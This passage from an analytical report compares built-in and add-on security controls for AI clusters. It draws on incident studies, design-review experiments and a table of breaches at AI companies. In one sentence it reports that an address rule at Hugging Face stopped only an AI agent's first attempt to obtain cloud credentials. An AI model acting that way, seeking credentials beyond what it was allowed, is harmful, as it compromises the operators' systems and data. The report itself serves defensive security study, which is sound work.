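Researchers can also ask which controls would have stopped each of a set of real incidents. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) did this for Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies basic security. A company that manages security for other organisations provided 50 incident reports, 45 of which had enough detail to use.

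For each incident, one researcher drew a tree of the events that led to the damage and marked where a control could have interrupted those events. A second researcher checked the tree, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how many of the 45 incidents each control could have interrupted. The last three controls come from a list of additional controls outside the scheme.

| Control | Incidents |
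|---|---|
| Firewalls | 39 |
| Secure configuration | 39 |
| Malware protection | 25 |
| Control of user access | 22 |
| Security updates | 19 |
| Logging and monitoring | 26 |
| Staff education | 23 |
| Policies | 20 |

Secure configuration, which is close to architecture, and firewalls, which can be built in or added on, lead the table. But secure configuration was seldom enough alone. The researchers found 209 points at which a control could have blocked an attack. The scheme's basic controls were enough at 108, additional controls were enough at 46, and both were needed at 55. The additional controls mattered more once an intruder was further inside.

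The figure for security updates, 19 of 45 (42%), is far below the 87.5% in an earlier assessment of the same scheme by Such and colleagues at Lancaster University. The two studies used different methods, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that patching became less effective. The earlier researchers randomly selected 200 published vulnerabilities and assessed whether the controls would protect four imaginary companies. Since most published vulnerabilities have a patch, and the researchers assumed that companies install patches promptly, patching was bound to do well. Badva and colleagues started from real attacks, many of which began with a deceptive email and needed no software flaw. Woods and Seymour add that attackers choose their targets, and that only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited.

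Hindsight makes this method overestimate how well every control works. Investigators who know an attacker's route can easily think of a firewall rule that would have blocked it, but the defender would have had to write that rule before the attack. The sample also contains only attacks that got far enough to need a report, so it omits those that existing controls stopped.

### Testing designs before an attack

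Tänzer (2013), in *The Influence of Architectural Styles on Security*, compared two designs on paper for the same system, an organisation that issues digital certificates. One design divided the software into layers and the other into separate services. Tänzer drew attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps, and estimated the risk of each step. This method holds the organisation and its requirements constant, which is not possible with insurance data. But the risk values are educated guesses, and there was no working system to attack.

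People also miss flaws when they review a design. In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues, 2019), six graduate students used a checklist to review about 30 pages of documents describing a home-monitoring system with 48 known design flaws. On average, the students found about half of the flaws in roughly two and a half hours, and 93% of the flaws they reported were real.

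If each reviewer independently found half the flaws, two would find about 75% between them and three about 88%. In practice they find fewer, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Four of the six students had trouble with the questions about data exposed in transit, often because the documents lacked the necessary detail. Six students are too few to show how well professionals would do, but one design review does not prove that a cluster's design is sound.

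#### Network segmentation

Segmentation would be the most relevant control to test, since it could limit how far an intruder gets into an AI cluster, but Woods and Seymour report no results for it. They explain that researchers tend to study what they can measure from outside, such as open ports and email servers, and rarely see how a company divides its internal network. The lack of results is therefore not evidence against segmentation.

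The Bristol network tests and Cisco's planned tests cover only whether the network blocks forbidden connections. Neither project measured whether a skilled attacker gets less far in a divided cluster than in an undivided one.

A red-team exercise, in which hired attackers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, could measure this at modest cost. Suppose the team starts on a compromised ingestion worker and tries to reach the model weights within a week. If it succeeded in 80% of attempts on a flat cluster and 30% on a divided one, detecting the difference would take about 12 attempts on each, according to the sample-size formula, which is rough for such small numbers. Because a single team would learn from each attempt, different teams should attack the two designs in random order. The exercise would measure how well the division contains an intruder, but not how often intruders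 arrive.

A sponsor that sells segmentation software could bias such a test by choosing a starting point that its product handles well, or by comparing a carefully configured product with a neglected network. Publishing the rules and the measure of success before the exercise would make this harder.

### Which controls would have stopped the AI breaches?

The definitions of architecture-level and add-on controls also apply to the breaches at AI companies. Every entry in the last two columns below is a judgement made in hindsight, because no victim has published enough detail to confirm it.

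| Incident | Step that spread the damage | Design boundary that would probably have stopped it | Added control that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From a dataset worker to internal clusters | No route from the worker's server to those clusters, and no credentials for them | An alert that reached staff within minutes |
| Fireworks, first breach | From an internal credential to customers' saved secrets | Encryption that internal credentials cannot undo | An alert when one credential opens many accounts |
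| Fireworks, second breach | From a cloud provider to customers' data | No customer data on development machines | Uncertain; same-day detection did not prevent the theft |
| Cursor | From old session records to business tools | Credentials that work only from approved networks | A scan to remove credentials from the records |
| Notion | From Fireworks's systems to stored transcripts | Classifying the conversations on Notion's own servers | None that is obvious |
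| Uber | From a vendor's credential to licence data | A credential that opens only the records a task needs | Better alerts; the existing ones did not fire |
| LiteLLM gateway | From a tool-testing feature to stored keys | Running the tools in a separate process without the keys | A timely patch, or a rule that blocks command shells |
| NEAR AI | From a model server to an old chat service | No route between the two | A timely patch, if one was available |

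The table lists a plausible design boundary for all eight incidents and a plausible added control for about five. These counts are too subjective to score one approach against the other, because another reader could reasonably fill in several cells differently. A better study would have two people classify each incident separately and report how often they agreed.

Most of the boundaries in the table would have limited the spread of an intrusion without preventing it. With no route to other clusters, the intruder at Hugging Face would still have controlled a dataset worker, and the company would still have had an incident, though a much smaller one. A count of breaches that ignored their severity would not show this benefit of segmentation.

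The performance of existing controls is firmer evidence than the effects missing ones might have had, and it was mixed for both built-in and add-on controls. Hugging Face's rule on approved addresses stopped only the AI agent's first attempt to get cloud credentials, and Cursor's read-only key protected the stored records from changes but not from theft. Monitoring detected the intrusions at both companies but missed the theft at Uber.

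Disclosed breaches are also a biased sample for this comparison. If an intruder cannot get past the first machine, the victim may have little to disclose, so the most effective designs are the least likely to appear in the table.

### The case for add-on controls

Add-on controls are often faster to introduce than design changes, although some design changes are just as quick. An operator can install monitoring software or block an address in a day, while Google needed years to reduce Android's memory-safety flaws. This speed matters when attackers are already exploiting a gateway and the operator needs protection the same day.

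Add-on controls can also protect systems that nobody is going to rebuild. Android still contains a lot of C and C++, and its hardened allocator protects that code without a rewrite. Many AI clusters similarly depend on drivers and libraries that the operator cannot change.

Detection is the strongest reason to keep add-on controls, because a boundary can fail without any sign. Suppose a cluster's design stops 90 of every 100 intrusions before they reach valuable data, and monitoring catches half of the rest in time, so that five succeed instead of ten. In a cluster with no internal boundaries, the same monitoring would stop 50 of the 100. A study that tested only monitoring would therefore show that it prevents far more losses in badly designed clusters, even though its success rate is the same.

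The calculation assumes that the two controls fail independently. This is more realistic if the monitoring runs on a separate device, such as a DPU, than if it runs on the monitored server.

However, every added product gives attackers more software to exploit. Woods and Seymour cite data on virtual private networks (VPNs), which companies use to protect remote connections. Coalition's customers with Fortinet devices exposed to the internet were three times as likely to file a claim, and another study found that organisations running Pulse Secure software were 2.6 times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack. Both findings are correlations, and the companies using these products may have had weaker security in other ways. But a VPN has to accept connections from the internet, so a flaw in one can give an attacker direct access to the company's network.

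Security software can also cause an outage without any attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's endpoint software crashed millions of Windows computers. Such software needs deep access to the operating system to detect intruders, and that access means its errors can stop the whole machine. On a training cluster, the same kind of error could halt every server in a job at once.

Other add-ons collect secrets in one place, as the LiteLLM gateway and NEAR AI's logs did. An operator can reduce these risks by giving each product only the access it needs and removing unused products.

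Built-in controls also have flaws, which can be much harder to repair. A company can replace a faulty VPN in weeks. But according to Intel, an update cannot fix the weakness behind TEE.fail, so customers who need protection from that attack have to wait for different chips.
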